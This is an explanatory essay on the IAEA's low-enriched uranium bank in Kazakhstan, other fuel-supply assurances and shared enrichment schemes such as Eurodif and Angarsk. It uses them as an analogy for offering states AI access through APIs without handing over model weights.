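# Nuclear fuel banks and shared enrichment as a model for AI access without weights

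## Why supply reactor fuel but withhold enrichment, and why ask the same of AI?

A nuclear fuel bank is a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the material used to make reactor fuel, kept for countries whose normal supply has failed. Enrichment means raising the share of one isotope, uranium-235, and the machines that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Since 1946, governments have repeatedly proposed schemes to supply states with fuel so that they don't need to enrich uranium themselves. The best-known result is a bank in Kazakhstan owned by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear agency. The bank has held about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium since 2019.

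AI could be supplied in a similar way. A few companies train the most capable models, known as frontier models, and many of them sell access over a network while keeping the models themselves. A state could in principle get the benefits of AI this way without owning the models. The nuclear record has some bearing on whether that would be wise for the state and whether it would keep anything dangerous out of reach, because suppliers and buyers of reactor fuel have been arguing over similar questions for eighty years.

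### Reactor fuel and bomb material

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. Only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction by itself, and most power reactors need a concentration above 0.7%. The common light-water reactor uses fuel with up to about 5% uranium-235. Enriched uranium is classed as low-enriched (LEU) below 20% and highly enriched (HEU) at 20% or above. Weapons typically use about 90%.

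In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (May 2026), the physicist John Holdren wrote that uranium could in theory explode once enriched to close to 20%, but that a bomb made from it would be hardly practical because of the mass needed. Uranium enriched to 5%, as in ordinary reactor fuel, cannot make a bomb at any mass, so a state with only that fuel, however much it has, cannot turn it into a uranium weapon.

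A recipient of reactor fuel lacks a way to separate the isotopes further. They are chemically almost identical and differ in mass by a little over 1%, so separating them is slow. Today's plants convert uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it in centrifuges at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules move toward the wall, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. Operators therefore connect hundreds or thousands of centrifuges in a cascade, in which each machine passes its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back. The cascade produces enriched uranium and depleted leftovers, which the industry calls tails. Going from 5% to 90% uranium-235 takes more passes through the same kind of machine.

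### How much of the work is already in the fuel

The whole policy problem arises because enriching uranium to 5% takes most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, though the percentage might suggest about a twentieth.

The industry measures enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). The formula, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, give it, comes to this:

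SWU = P·V(xp) + T·V(xt) − F·V(xf), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x/(1 − x))

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that stream. The function V, derived by the physicist Paul Dirac, scores how well sorted a material is. It is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises toward purity in either one. Separative work is the total score of what leaves the plant minus the total score of what went in. The calculations below need only four values of V.

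| Material | Uranium-235 | V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Tails | 0.25% | 5.959 |
| Natural uranium | 0.711% | 4.869 |
| LEU for a power reactor | 4.95% | 2.662 |
| Weapons material | 90% | 1.758 |

Suppose an operator wants 1 kg of LEU at 4.95% uranium-235, the upper limit for the stock in Kazakhstan according to the IAEA's *What is Low Enriched Uranium (LEU) and how it is stored*. Enrichment conserves uranium-235, so the feed must be (xp − xt)/(xf − xt) times the product, where xp, xf and xt are the uranium-235 concentrations of the product, feed and tails. That is (4.95 − 0.25)/(0.711 − 0.25), or 10.2 kg of natural uranium, of which 9.2 kg ends up as tails. The enrichment work is 1 × 2.662 + 9.195 × 5.959 − 10.195 × 4.869, or about 7.8 SWU. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, an industry reference page, gives 7.9 SWU for slightly richer fuel at 5%, which supports this estimate.

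Producing 90 tonnes of LEU takes about 700,000 SWU, at 7.8 SWU per kilogram. A large reactor needs about 140,000 SWU a year, so the bank holds enough enrichment to supply one for roughly five years. These figures assume that the 90 tonnes are uranium, although the IAEA describes the stock as 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, which would contain only about 61 tonnes of uranium. The IAEA also reports receiving 60 full cylinders. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan approves an agreement with IAEA to create an LEU reserve* (2015) puts the uranium in a full cylinder at 1,550 kg, or 93 tonnes in all, so the 90 tonnes are almost certainly uranium.

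The same LEU can also be used as feed for weapons material. If the operator has plenty of it and does not strip the leftovers below the natural level of 0.711%, one kilogram of HEU at 90% takes 21 kg of the LEU and about 43 SWU of further work. Making those 21 kg already took about 165 SWU, so 79% of the total of 208 SWU is done before the operator starts enriching the LEU further.

The share of enrichment work already done in reactor fuel depends somewhat on how much uranium-235 is left in the leftovers, but the argument holds with either figure below. Holdren gets 71% by starting from 5% fuel, enriching it to 93%, and stripping the leftovers to 0.3% at every stage. That suits an operator who is short of low-enriched uranium and wants to extract all the uranium-235 possible. For an operator in a hurry with a large stock, the share is closer to four fifths.

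Enriching uranium for a reactor removes most of the unwanted material, so further enrichment to weapons grade handles only a small fraction of the original mass. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. A plant must remove about 860 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 5% uranium-235, but only about 130 more to reach 90%. The World Nuclear Association says that a tonne of natural uranium yields 120 to 130 kg of reactor fuel, or 5.6 kg of weapons-grade material.

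### Why the plant is the problem

An enrichment plant sized to fuel one power station is very large for a weapons programme. In Holdren's example, a 1,000-megawatt reactor uses 20 tonnes of 5% LEU a year, which would take about 2,900 modern centrifuges running continuously to produce. The same centrifuges could instead produce enough HEU for about 15 to 30 bombs a year, depending on how much the design needs.

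An enrichment plant can also be too small to fuel a power reactor but large enough to make material for weapons. Before the American strikes of June 2025, estimates of Iran's enrichment capacity ranged from 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. The country's single power reactor, at Bushehr, needs around 150,000 and gets its fuel from Russia. Yet even the lower estimate would in theory have yielded enough HEU for about six simple bombs a year. Outside observers can therefore infer little about an owner's purpose from the size of a plant. Holdren thinks a mixture of motives is most likely in Iran's case: a weapons option, insurance against a Russian cutoff, and a start on fuelling future reactors.

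The speed of centrifuges makes this worse. Each stage of the older gaseous-diffusion plants separated very little, so a plant needed a great many stages. Centrifuges separate far more per stage, and each holds only a few grams of gas. Wood and colleagues conclude that operators could feed a cascade its own low-enriched product and begin making HEU within days. Starting with a stock of LEU shortens the process further. In their calculations for an early Pakistani centrifuge, about 2,000 machines starting from LEU could make as much HEU in a year as nearly 6,000 starting from natural uranium. That threefold gain is smaller than the four-fifths figure would suggest, partly because their LEU was enriched to 3.5%, so less of the work had already been done.

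A centrifuge plant is also easier to hide than the diffusion plants that preceded it. It draws about as much power per square metre as a food-service building, while a diffusion plant drew about sixty times more. According to Wood and colleagues, the traces of gas it leaks are too faint to detect beyond a few kilometres, so finding a plant at an unknown location is close to impractical.

### The treaty, the inspectors and the offer of fuel

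Under the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. States that had tested a weapon before 1967 promise to negotiate toward disarmament and not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons. Article IV preserves an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. It does not mention enrichment, and states have disputed ever since whether the right includes it.

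Article III obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection for detecting any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verifications in the field. Its inspectors use a measure called the significant quantity, roughly the material for one early bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) quotes the agency's definition as 25 kg of uranium-235 if it is in HEU and 75 kg if it is in LEU. A full cylinder of the Kazakh bank's LEU contains about 77 kg of uranium-235.

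Safeguards do not stop a state from turning a civilian plant into a military one, but they are meant to let inspectors raise the alarm early enough for other governments to act. This worked tolerably well when conversion took a long time, but it works much less well against a conversion that begins within days. A state could also get there without cheating. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets any party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and a state that left with a running enrichment plant and a stock of low-enriched uranium (LEU) would already have most of a weapons programme.

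For several decades, some governments have therefore wanted to keep the number of enrichment plants small. In *Remarks at the National Defense University*, US President George W. Bush (2004) argued that states do not need enrichment to have nuclear power. He said exporters should ensure that states have "reliable access at reasonable cost" to reactor fuel, so long as those states renounce enrichment and reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used fuel). He also said the Nuclear Suppliers Group, then 40 exporting countries, should refuse to sell enrichment equipment to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant.

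A country can run reactors without enriching its own uranium. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel, and most countries with reactors buy their enrichment abroad. But this is a good reason for a government to give up enrichment only as long as others keep selling it. Of the world's 61.5 million SWU of yearly capacity in 2022, the World Nuclear Association attributes all but about 0.1 million to four companies, and 27.1 million to Russia's Rosatom alone. The Chinese company among the four mainly serves its home market. A state that accepts Bush's terms therefore relies on three or so suppliers, and the governments behind them, for its nuclear electricity. A supply assurance, which is any promise or reserve meant to convince a buyer that supply will continue, has to address that worry.

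The Kazakh bank follows a softer version of the bargain. *IAEA LEU Bank*, a 2017 fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the private organisation that provided the bank's initial funding, presents the bank as a way for countries to avoid the risks and costs of enrichment if they so choose. Bush's offer would have required countries to renounce enrichment in exchange for fuel. Countries that use the bank give up no rights, but they have one less reason to want an enrichment plant.

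In either version, the supplier hands over material with most of the enrichment work already done. The bank stores its LEU as uranium hexafluoride, which fuel makers can turn into many kinds of fuel but which can also be fed directly into a centrifuge. For this reason, Wood and colleagues recommended in 2008 that states with small enrichment plants keep their enriched uranium off-site and in another chemical form, such as oxide. Reactor fuel is safe to give a state when inspectors account for it and the state has no enrichment plant, declared or hidden, to put it through. If either condition fails, the fuel brings the state closer to a bomb. The supplier therefore cares at least as much about what else the customer owns as about the fuel, which makes the bargain intrusive even when fuel is cheap and plentiful.

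### The same question about AI

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Developers set these weights through training, in which they run the model on enormous quantities of text, images and other data and adjust the numbers until it performs well. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the part of development that uses the most computing power, with later refinements usually needing much less. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre.

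Training produces a file. Running that file on a new input to get an output, such as an answer to a question or computer code, is called inference. One inference uses a tiny fraction of the computing that a training run does. But users request so many that inference already took up most AI computing in 2024, according to an estimate by Sastry and colleagues.

A developer can let others use a model in two ways. It can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone with enough computers can then run the model for any purpose and alter it, including by training it to answer requests the developer taught it to refuse. Or the developer can keep the weights in its own data centres and offer access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive outputs. An API customer gets only inference, and the provider can read the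 requests, refuse some of them, limit how many it serves, or close the account.

The case for withholding model weights broadly resembles the case for withholding centrifuges. Sastry and colleagues expect AI to bring benefits in health care, energy and public services, and they list biological weapons, mass surveillance and large-scale influence operations among its possible dangers. The same general-purpose model may contribute to both the benefits and the dangers. They also observe that trained models are easy to share and hard to withhold once shared, whereas chips are physical objects that can be counted and tracked. A government that regretted supplying uranium could at least send inspectors to look for it, but nobody can recall a file from everyone who has copied it.

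Their own nuclear comparison, in an appendix, is between two inputs, uranium and computing power. Access without weights suggests a comparison with finished reactor fuel instead, in which states receive what the technology produces while only a few parties control the means of producing it.

A state can use an AI model without holding its weights, as companies and public bodies do every day. It is less clear whether a state could come to depend on such access in its hospitals, ministries and industry, and so forgo training frontier models of its own. That depends partly on technical questions and partly on trust. Some uses may need the weights, and withholding them may not stop a customer from gaining the model's abilities, because the customer can train its own model on the outputs, a practice known as distillation. Governments, like buyers of reactor fuel, were already worried about relying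 on foreign suppliers before anyone offered them such a bargain. Sastry and colleagues warn that states relying on computing in foreign or foreign-owned data centres may be exposed to espionage, sabotage, price rises and political interference. By early 2024 Britain, France and Germany were debating "sovereign" AI capability, meaning capability on their own soil and perhaps under their own control.

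## How does the IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan work?

The bank in Kazakhstan began with an offer in September 2006, when Sam Nunn, a former US senator and co-chairman of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), told the IAEA in Vienna that NTI would give $50 million toward a stock of LEU owned by the agency. The money came from the investor Warren Buffett. According to Physics Today's *IAEA launches fuel bank for low-enriched uranium* (2017), Nunn had suggested that others match the sum, but Buffett wanted them to give twice as much. Governments therefore had to find $100 million, and the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors had to approve the bank. NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank* says that the offer was due to lapse after two years and that Buffett granted three one-year extensions.

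The United States pledged about $50 million, the European Union up to €24.4 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kuwait's pledge in March 2009 took the total past the threshold, and the Board approved the bank in December 2010 with no votes against. Only Kazakhstan formally offered to host it. Negotiating the terms took about three and a half years. Rauf (2015), who coordinated the IAEA's work on fuel assurances until 2012, attributes this to inexperience on both sides and to the agency's own demands.

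The IAEA and Kazakhstan signed the host agreement in August 2015. The IAEA owns the LEU and pays one euro a year to store it in a building at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen. Kazakhstan pays for the building and the storage and is responsible for safety and security. The agreement renews automatically every ten years unless either party ends it. The French company Orano delivered the first 32 cylinders on 17 October 2019, and the IAEA counts the bank as operational from that day. The Kazakh company Kazatomprom delivered the other 28 in December, thirteen years after Nunn's offer and almost five years behind the bank's original schedule.

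Governments that export uranium often keep a right, known in the trade as a flag, to approve any later transfer of it. Some supplier states wanted to keep this right over the bank's stock, which would have let a government that had just cut off a customer stop the bank from helping that customer. Rauf reports that the IAEA's secretariat objected and said it would buy only LEU free of conditions that conflicted with the bank's purpose.

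### What a state has to show

A government that wants fuel from the bank applies to the IAEA. Under the IAEA's rules, exceptional circumstances must have disrupted LEU supplies to a nuclear power plant, and the state must have failed to get LEU on the market, from another government or by any other means. According to an NTI fact sheet, the cause also must not be technical or commercial, so a price dispute or a breakdown at the supplier's plant would not count. A supplier government blocking exports for political reasons could count, but only if no one else would sell.

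The state must also pass three safeguards tests:

- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all of its nuclear material under IAEA inspection.
- The agency's latest annual safeguards report found no diversion of its declared nuclear material.
- The Board has no safeguards issue concerning the state under consideration.

India and Pakistan both run power reactors but could not use the bank because they have no comprehensive safeguards agreement. According to an NTI comparison of the fuel banks, a state does not need to have signed an Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access to help them look for undeclared activities.

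This leaves a gap, because a finding about declared material cannot rule out a hidden enrichment plant. While the criteria were still in draft, Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, proposed also requiring that the secretariat had found no indication of anything it judged a possible proliferation concern. This would have protected better against a secret weapons programme but made the promise of fuel less dependable. The adopted criteria favour predictability, since a government can check in advance whether it has a safeguards agreement in force but cannot know what IAEA officials will come to suspect.

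### Who decides, and who pays

The IAEA's Director General decides whether a request meets the criteria and keeps the Board informed. The Board does not vote on each sale, so a buyer does not have to win over many of the governments it may have fallen out with. The Board still has some indirect control, since it can close the bank to a state by taking up a safeguards issue. The NTI comparison notes that states the IAEA has criticised, such as Iran, may not regard the agency or its Director General as neutral.

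An approved state signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank. The Ulba plant prepares the cylinders for shipment only after the state has paid. The IAEA then uses the money to buy replacement LEU, so the bank should be able to supply the next customer once the new material arrives.

The restocking rule also means that the customer carries the whole risk of a rise in price. *The Agency’s Financial Statements for 2024* (2025) lists the IAEA's LEU enriched to 4.95% at its original cost of about €782 per kilogram. The spot price at the end of 2024 was about €4,284. The IAEA paid less than €16 million for the 20 tonnes a large reactor needs each year, but a customer at the end of 2024 would have had to pay about €86 million. For the entire stock, the figures are €55 million and about €300 million. The bank therefore insures a state against having no fuel to buy, but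 not against high prices, and a disruption serious enough to open the bank would probably raise prices.

### Getting the fuel out

The recipient takes ownership of the LEU at the Ulba plant and is then responsible for transporting it and for any accident on the way. Rauf says this arrangement was designed to limit the IAEA's liability.

Kazakhstan is landlocked, so shipments to most customers have to cross Russia or China. Under a 2015 agreement with the IAEA, Russia's state nuclear company Rosatom must ensure that the LEU passes safely and on time, and Russia may not tax, restrict or interfere with it. The IAEA later made a transit agreement with China. So far the routes have carried LEU only into the bank. Orano's delivery went by truck to a French port, by ship to Russia and by train to Oskemen, and took more than four weeks, according to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*. The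 Kazatomprom material was Kazakh uranium that a Russian plant had enriched.

The bank is less independent of the big suppliers than its ownership suggests. If Russia cut off a state's fuel supply, that state would not need Russia's consent to buy the LEU, but it would need either Russia or China to let the train through. Both countries have promised to allow this, but their promises have not yet been tested in an emergency.

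### What the recipient may do with it

The supply agreement lets a state use the LEU only to make fuel for a power reactor. According to Rauf's summary of the model agreement, the fuel must go to the plant whose supply was disrupted and stay there unless the IAEA agrees to another location. The state may not use the LEU for weapons or any other military purpose. Without the IAEA's consent, it also may not enrich the LEU further, reprocess it, or transfer it to another country. Some of these limits also apply to the plutonium that forms in the fuel while the reactor runs. The state must meet IAEA standards for safety and physical protection, and the agency can report a breach to the UN Security Council. Rauf considers the terms stricter than any national export controls.

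The bank does not require a state to give up enrichment in general. Its ban on further enrichment covers only the LEU it supplies. A country could build its own centrifuge plant and remain eligible, provided the plant was under safeguards and the Board had no open issue about it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Kazakhstan Approved as Fuel Bank Site* (2015), some early fuel-bank proposals did require states to renounce enrichment, but many of the developing countries they were aimed at objected. The IAEA dropped the idea.

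### How far 90 tonnes goes

The IAEA describes the stock as enough for one full core of a 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor, or for three partial reloads. According to the 2024 accounts, the cylinders hold 63.1 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4.95% and 27.1 tonnes enriched to 1.6%. With tails at 0.25%, the two grades together took about 530,000 SWU to make, compared with about 700,000 for 90 tonnes of the richer grade. A large reactor would use 530,000 SWU in a little under four years.

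Having two grades makes the bank more useful, since reactors need different enrichment levels and a processor can blend the two to reach any level in between. The bank's three reloads are less than 1% of the world market, which Rauf put at more than 380 reloads a year. They could supply a country with one large reactor through a long dispute, but would make almost no difference if a major supplier stopped exporting to everyone.

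No reactor can burn the uranium hexafluoride that the bank holds. A manufacturer first has to turn it into oxide powder, press the powder into pellets, seal the pellets in metal tubes and bundle the tubes into assemblies built for a particular type of reactor. The bank does not guarantee that anyone will do this. The recipient has to find a commercial fuel maker itself, and its nuclear regulator has to accept that maker's assemblies.

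The bank can replace a state's supply of enriched uranium, but not the fabrication of that uranium into fuel. This may not matter much to a state that buys enriched uranium from one company and has another make the fuel. Other states buy finished assemblies from a single supplier that does both, so they lose both if it stops deliveries. Russia made the fuel for roughly 35% of the world market in 2017, according to Physics Today.

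NTI acknowledges that both supporters and early critics of the bank raised this problem. The case for leaving fabrication out was mostly practical. Assemblies come in so many designs that a reserve of each would cost far more, while the same LEU can serve most reactors. Rauf also told NTI that it made sense to start with enrichment because that is the part of the business that raises proliferation concerns. That is a fair reason if the aim is to limit the spread of enrichment plants, but a power company needs assemblies it can load, so for it the bank covers half of the risk.

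### The other assurances

Three other schemes offer some protection against a cutoff. They differ mainly in whose promise the buyer has to trust.

Russia has set aside 120 tonnes of LEU at Angarsk in Siberia under a March 2010 agreement with the IAEA, which valued the reserve at about $250 million at the time. Russia owns the material and pays for its storage and safeguards. As at the Kazakh bank, the Director General decides on requests, and the supply disruption must not have technical or commercial causes. Horner reports in *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* that the Board gave up case-by-case approval here too. If a request succeeds, the IAEA asks Russia to bring the LEU to St. Petersburg, where the recipient takes possession of it and pays the market price. The proceeds go toward refilling the reserve.

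Under Britain's Nuclear Fuel Assurance, which took effect in March 2011, a supplier government signs an agreement with the customer state and the IAEA and promises not to interrupt an existing enrichment contract. Britain holds no special stock for the scheme. Under the draft model agreement, as the IAEA describes it, the supplier government can demand only compliance with its international obligations and its published export licensing standards. The promise directly addresses buyers' fear that a government will stop a company's deliveries, but it doesn't help a customer whose supplier is in a country that has made no such promise.

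The US government owns a separate reserve, the American Assured Fuel Supply, which became available in August 2011. US nuclear export law governs shipments abroad, so a foreign buyer has to be on acceptable terms with the government.

| Scheme | Who owns the LEU | What triggers it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank, Kazakhstan | IAEA (90 tonnes) | Exceptional disruption, with no other source of LEU | Comprehensive safeguards; no open issue before the Board; buyer pays to restock |
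| Angarsk reserve | Russia (120 tonnes) | Disruption for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial | Comprehensive safeguards; no open issue before the Board; market price |
| American Assured Fuel Supply | United States | Disruption of commercial supply | American export law |
| British Nuclear Fuel Assurance | No reserve | Threat of government interference with an existing contract | Agreement with the supplier government and the IAEA; supplier's published export standards |

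The Russian reserve at Angarsk is larger than the Kazakh bank and cost the IAEA's donors nothing, but a customer that Russia had cut off would depend on Russia to release the LEU. The American reserve has the same weakness for a customer that had fallen out with the United States. Each reserve is therefore more useful to the other supplier's customers. Only the Kazakh bank holds LEU that no supplier government owns, which is the best argument for having built it when the other reserves already existed or were being set up.

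### A reserve nobody has used

No state appears to have drawn on the bank. The stock has the same value in the IAEA's accounts at the end of 2024 as a year earlier, and the quantities still add up to just over 90 tonnes. An undated Astana Times report, *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, cites the Ulba plant as saying that nobody had requested fuel since the bank opened in 2019.

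As far as outsiders can tell, the bank is in good order. An IAEA team reviewed its safety and security in September 2025 and, according to Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025), found the necessary measures in place and recommended some improvements. In May 2026, Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026) described Kazakhstan as still hosting the bank. The Iranian stockpile would need a separate arrangement because it is enriched close to weapons grade, and the host agreement limits the bank to 60 cylinders of LEU, all of which are full.

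Money is not a pressing problem either. The donors' original $150 million was meant to cover setting up the bank and running it until 2036. Rauf had expected the LEU, its cylinders and its delivery to cost at least $130 million, but the LEU itself cost only about €55 million. In 2024 the bank's fund spent €674,000 and earned €643,000 from investments.

NTI thinks the bank may be a success even if it is never used. The bank has done its job if it reassures a government enough to decide against enrichment, even if that government then buys all its fuel on the market. The IAEA's secretariat likewise wrote in 2010 that it had designed the bank for rare use.

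John Ritch, then head of the World Nuclear Association, was more doubtful when the Board approved the plan. In World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank*, he said that nobody had explained why governments that denied fuel to a country that kept its commitments would then supply it through the IAEA. His objection is weaker against a bank that already owns its LEU and can sell it without asking those governments. But the bank's entry conditions give another reason for doubt. A state qualifies only if every seller has turned it down, and in 2015, by Rauf's account, the world had more enrichment capacity than it needed. A state that every seller refuses has probably alarmed them by its nuclear conduct, and the Board is then likely to have an open issue that also bars the state from the bank. The bank could still help in unusual cases, such as when a war blocks transport or a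 country in good standing with the inspectors faces a political boycott.

The insurance reading remains only a possibility unless some government gave up enrichment, or never started it, because of the bank. The United Arab Emirates is the closest candidate in NTI's history, but a weak one, because it ruled out enrichment as national policy, planned to rely on the market, and was paying into the bank years before the bank held any LEU. On the evidence so far, Ritch was closer to the truth about how much buyers needed the bank. The bank is still cheap enough to run that it could be worth keeping if it changes even one government's decision.

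## What would it mean to put enrichment itself under shared control?

A fuel bank doesn't change who owns the enrichment plants, but other schemes would. The strictest would have taken enrichment away from national governments altogether, while the loosest lets three governments pool their technology and each keep a plant.

A state that joins a shared enrichment scheme, or one of the multinational AI projects that some people now propose, may get a share in the company, a claim on its output, a vote on how it is run, or knowledge of how the machines work. It can get some of these without the others. For example, a state can own shares and sit on the board without being able to build a centrifuge.

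### The plans of 1946

In January 1946 the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, how the world might control atomic energy. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, developed most of the ideas. Their work became the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

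*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as excerpted by Atomic Archive, argued that inspection alone could not police the competition as long as nations ran rival programmes. It therefore proposed denying nations and their citizens the legal right to do the dangerous work at all. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and would run the enrichment plants itself. Nations could still do research and other work that the report classed as safe.

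This would have made violations much easier to recognise, because any national enrichment plant would have been one, whatever its size or stated purpose.

Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Loukianova's *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk* quotes his demand for "managerial control or ownership" of all atomic activities that could endanger world security. Baruch also said that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto punishment of a violator.

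The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who would give something up first. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would renounce a technology it did not yet have, while the United States, the only country with the bomb, would keep its weapons until the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before any such system began. It also refused to give up its veto, distrusted an authority in which Western governments would have a majority, and was already working on its own bomb.

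### The revival after 2003

The IAEA and its members studied regional fuel plants, plutonium storage and supply assurances through the late 1970s and the 1980s without building anything. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, reopened the subject in 2003 by proposing that civilian programmes handle weapon-usable material only under multilateral control, with assured fuel supplies in return. In 2004 he appointed a group of experts under Bruno Pellaud, a former head of IAEA safeguards, to work out the options. The IAEA published their findings as *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (INFCIRC/640, 2005).

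The group suggested five approaches, to be introduced gradually:

- long-term commercial contracts with government backing;
- international supply guarantees involving the IAEA, such as a fuel bank;
- voluntary conversion of existing national plants into multinational ones;
- new plants under joint ownership or management, particularly regional ones;
- if nuclear power expanded greatly, a fuel cycle with stronger multilateral arrangements by region or continent.

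All of this was voluntary. The group considered a binding rule that only multinational plants could enrich uranium, and concluded that it would change the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons would probably accept such a rule only if it applied to everyone and the states with weapons took further steps toward disarmament, and the Baruch Plan failed over a similar argument.

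The experts also identified a tradeoff in sharing a plant. Staff from several countries can watch one another, which makes it harder for the host to divert uranium. But the more those staff learn about the machines, the more people can take that knowledge home, so the designs may be easier to steal.

Governments and companies then produced about a dozen proposals. One was the US Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, which a National Academies list dates to February 2006. Under that plan, a few supplier countries would lease fuel to others and take it back after use, and the customers would not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. The suppliers would have kept control of their plants, but they would have had to accept other countries' spent fuel. The IAEA's experts had already called this the weak part of any leasing scheme because voters might not accept it. The Obama administration dropped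 the programme's plans for commercial reprocessing in the United States in 2009.

Germany went much further in May 2007, proposing that a host country hand over land for the IAEA to administer, that interested states pay for an enrichment plant there, and that the IAEA control exports according to criteria set in advance. Customers would not have to trust any one supplier government, but they would still have to trust the host, whose police and army would surround the site and which could expel foreign staff and seize the plant.

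Nobody built the plant that Germany proposed. Anton Khlopkov, in the study of Russia's schemes that opens Yudin's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011), points out that Russia's plan, unlike the German one, didn't need a new plant. A new plant was hard to justify commercially because world capacity already exceeded demand. The IAEA experts put capacity in 2004–05 at about 50 million SWU a year and demand at about 38 million.

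### Eurodif: output without the technology

The experts had two working examples to study, both from the 1970s. Several European governments wanted enrichment that did not depend on the United States, and sharing the cost made it affordable. Neither project began as a non-proliferation measure.

France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran were the founding partners of Eurodif and paid for one large gaseous-diffusion plant in France. Each partner received output in proportion to its investment, and the plant was meant to supply the partners' own reactors. Only France knew how to make the barriers, the porous membranes that separate the isotopes, so the other partners owned part of the plant and bought its output without learning how to build one.

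The IAEA experts thought this model was better for preventing the spread of enrichment because partners received only fuel. They also saw two drawbacks for the partners.

Eurodif's partners were entitled to a share of the plant's output, but they were also obliged to buy it. Italy's share was 23%. At the plant's nominal capacity of 10.8 million SWU a year, that was about 2.5 million SWU, enough for roughly 18 large reactors at present rates of use. Italy never had more than four reactors running at once but still had to take and pay for its share, so it tried to renegotiate. Iran's nuclear plans shrank too, and after a long dispute with France it got most of its initial investment back. As partners withdrew or cut back, the French share grew and Eurodif became less multinational.

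The other drawback appeared when diffusion became obsolete and the plant needed replacing with centrifuges. The foreign partners could take part in the broad decision but could not see the detailed assessment of technical risks, so they had to rely on France's judgement about where to invest.

France could physically have stopped deliveries to any partner at any time, but the experts described the European partners' supply as irrevocable. That may fairly have described how France treated its neighbours, but the security of their supply depended on French policy and on the many other ties between those countries. Partners without such ties had less reason to rely on French deliveries.

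### Angarsk: shares in a company without centrifuges

Russia's International Uranium Enrichment Centre, at Angarsk in Siberia, grew out of a failed offer to Iran. Loukianova traces the centre to late 2005, when Russia proposed that Iran co-own an enrichment venture on Russian soil. Iran turned the offer down, though negotiators returned to the idea in other forms in 2025 and 2026. After the refusal, President Vladimir Putin offered a broader version to any interested country, and Russia and Kazakhstan signed the founding agreement in May 2007. Armenia and Ukraine joined later.

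The centre is a Russian joint-stock company that reserves capacity at the neighbouring Angarsk plant and owns no centrifuges itself. In 2010 it reserved 600,000 of the plant's 2.6 million SWU a year. Kazakhstan, Armenia and Ukraine were each to hold a 10% stake, guaranteeing each country 60,000 SWU a year at market prices. That is about half of what one large reactor uses, and Ukraine had fifteen reactors.

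Members receive dividends, take part in running the company and must agree before anyone else can join. But Russia keeps at least half the shares plus one, and the company doesn't run the enrichment plant. Article 9 of the founding agreement bars Russia from transferring enrichment technology, in whole or in part, to the centre, its members or their citizens.

The low price of a share suggests how little control came with it. Kazakhstan paid 2.6 million roubles, about $100,000, for its 10%. It also held half of a separate Russian–Kazakh company that owned a quarter of a real enrichment plant, at Novouralsk. It sold all but one share of that holding in 2020 for about $100 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakh-Russian enrichment JV completes share sale*.

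Accounts differ on whether members had to renounce enrichment. Loukianova reports that the centre's charter required it, but the founding agreement, which Yudin reprints, has no such condition. According to Khlopkov, a draft would have admitted only countries without enrichment plants, but the negotiators removed the clause shortly before the signing because several governments objected. The final text instead gives priority to members that are not developing enrichment at home.

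Russia could stop deliveries at the plant, on the railway or at the port, which are all Russian, or by refusing the export licences they need. In the agreement on the LEU reserve at the same site, Russia promises the IAEA to issue the necessary licences promptly. The centre's founding agreement contains no comparable promise to its shareholders. If a member complains, a joint commission can make recommendations, but only unanimously. If that doesn't settle the complaint, the governments have to negotiate.

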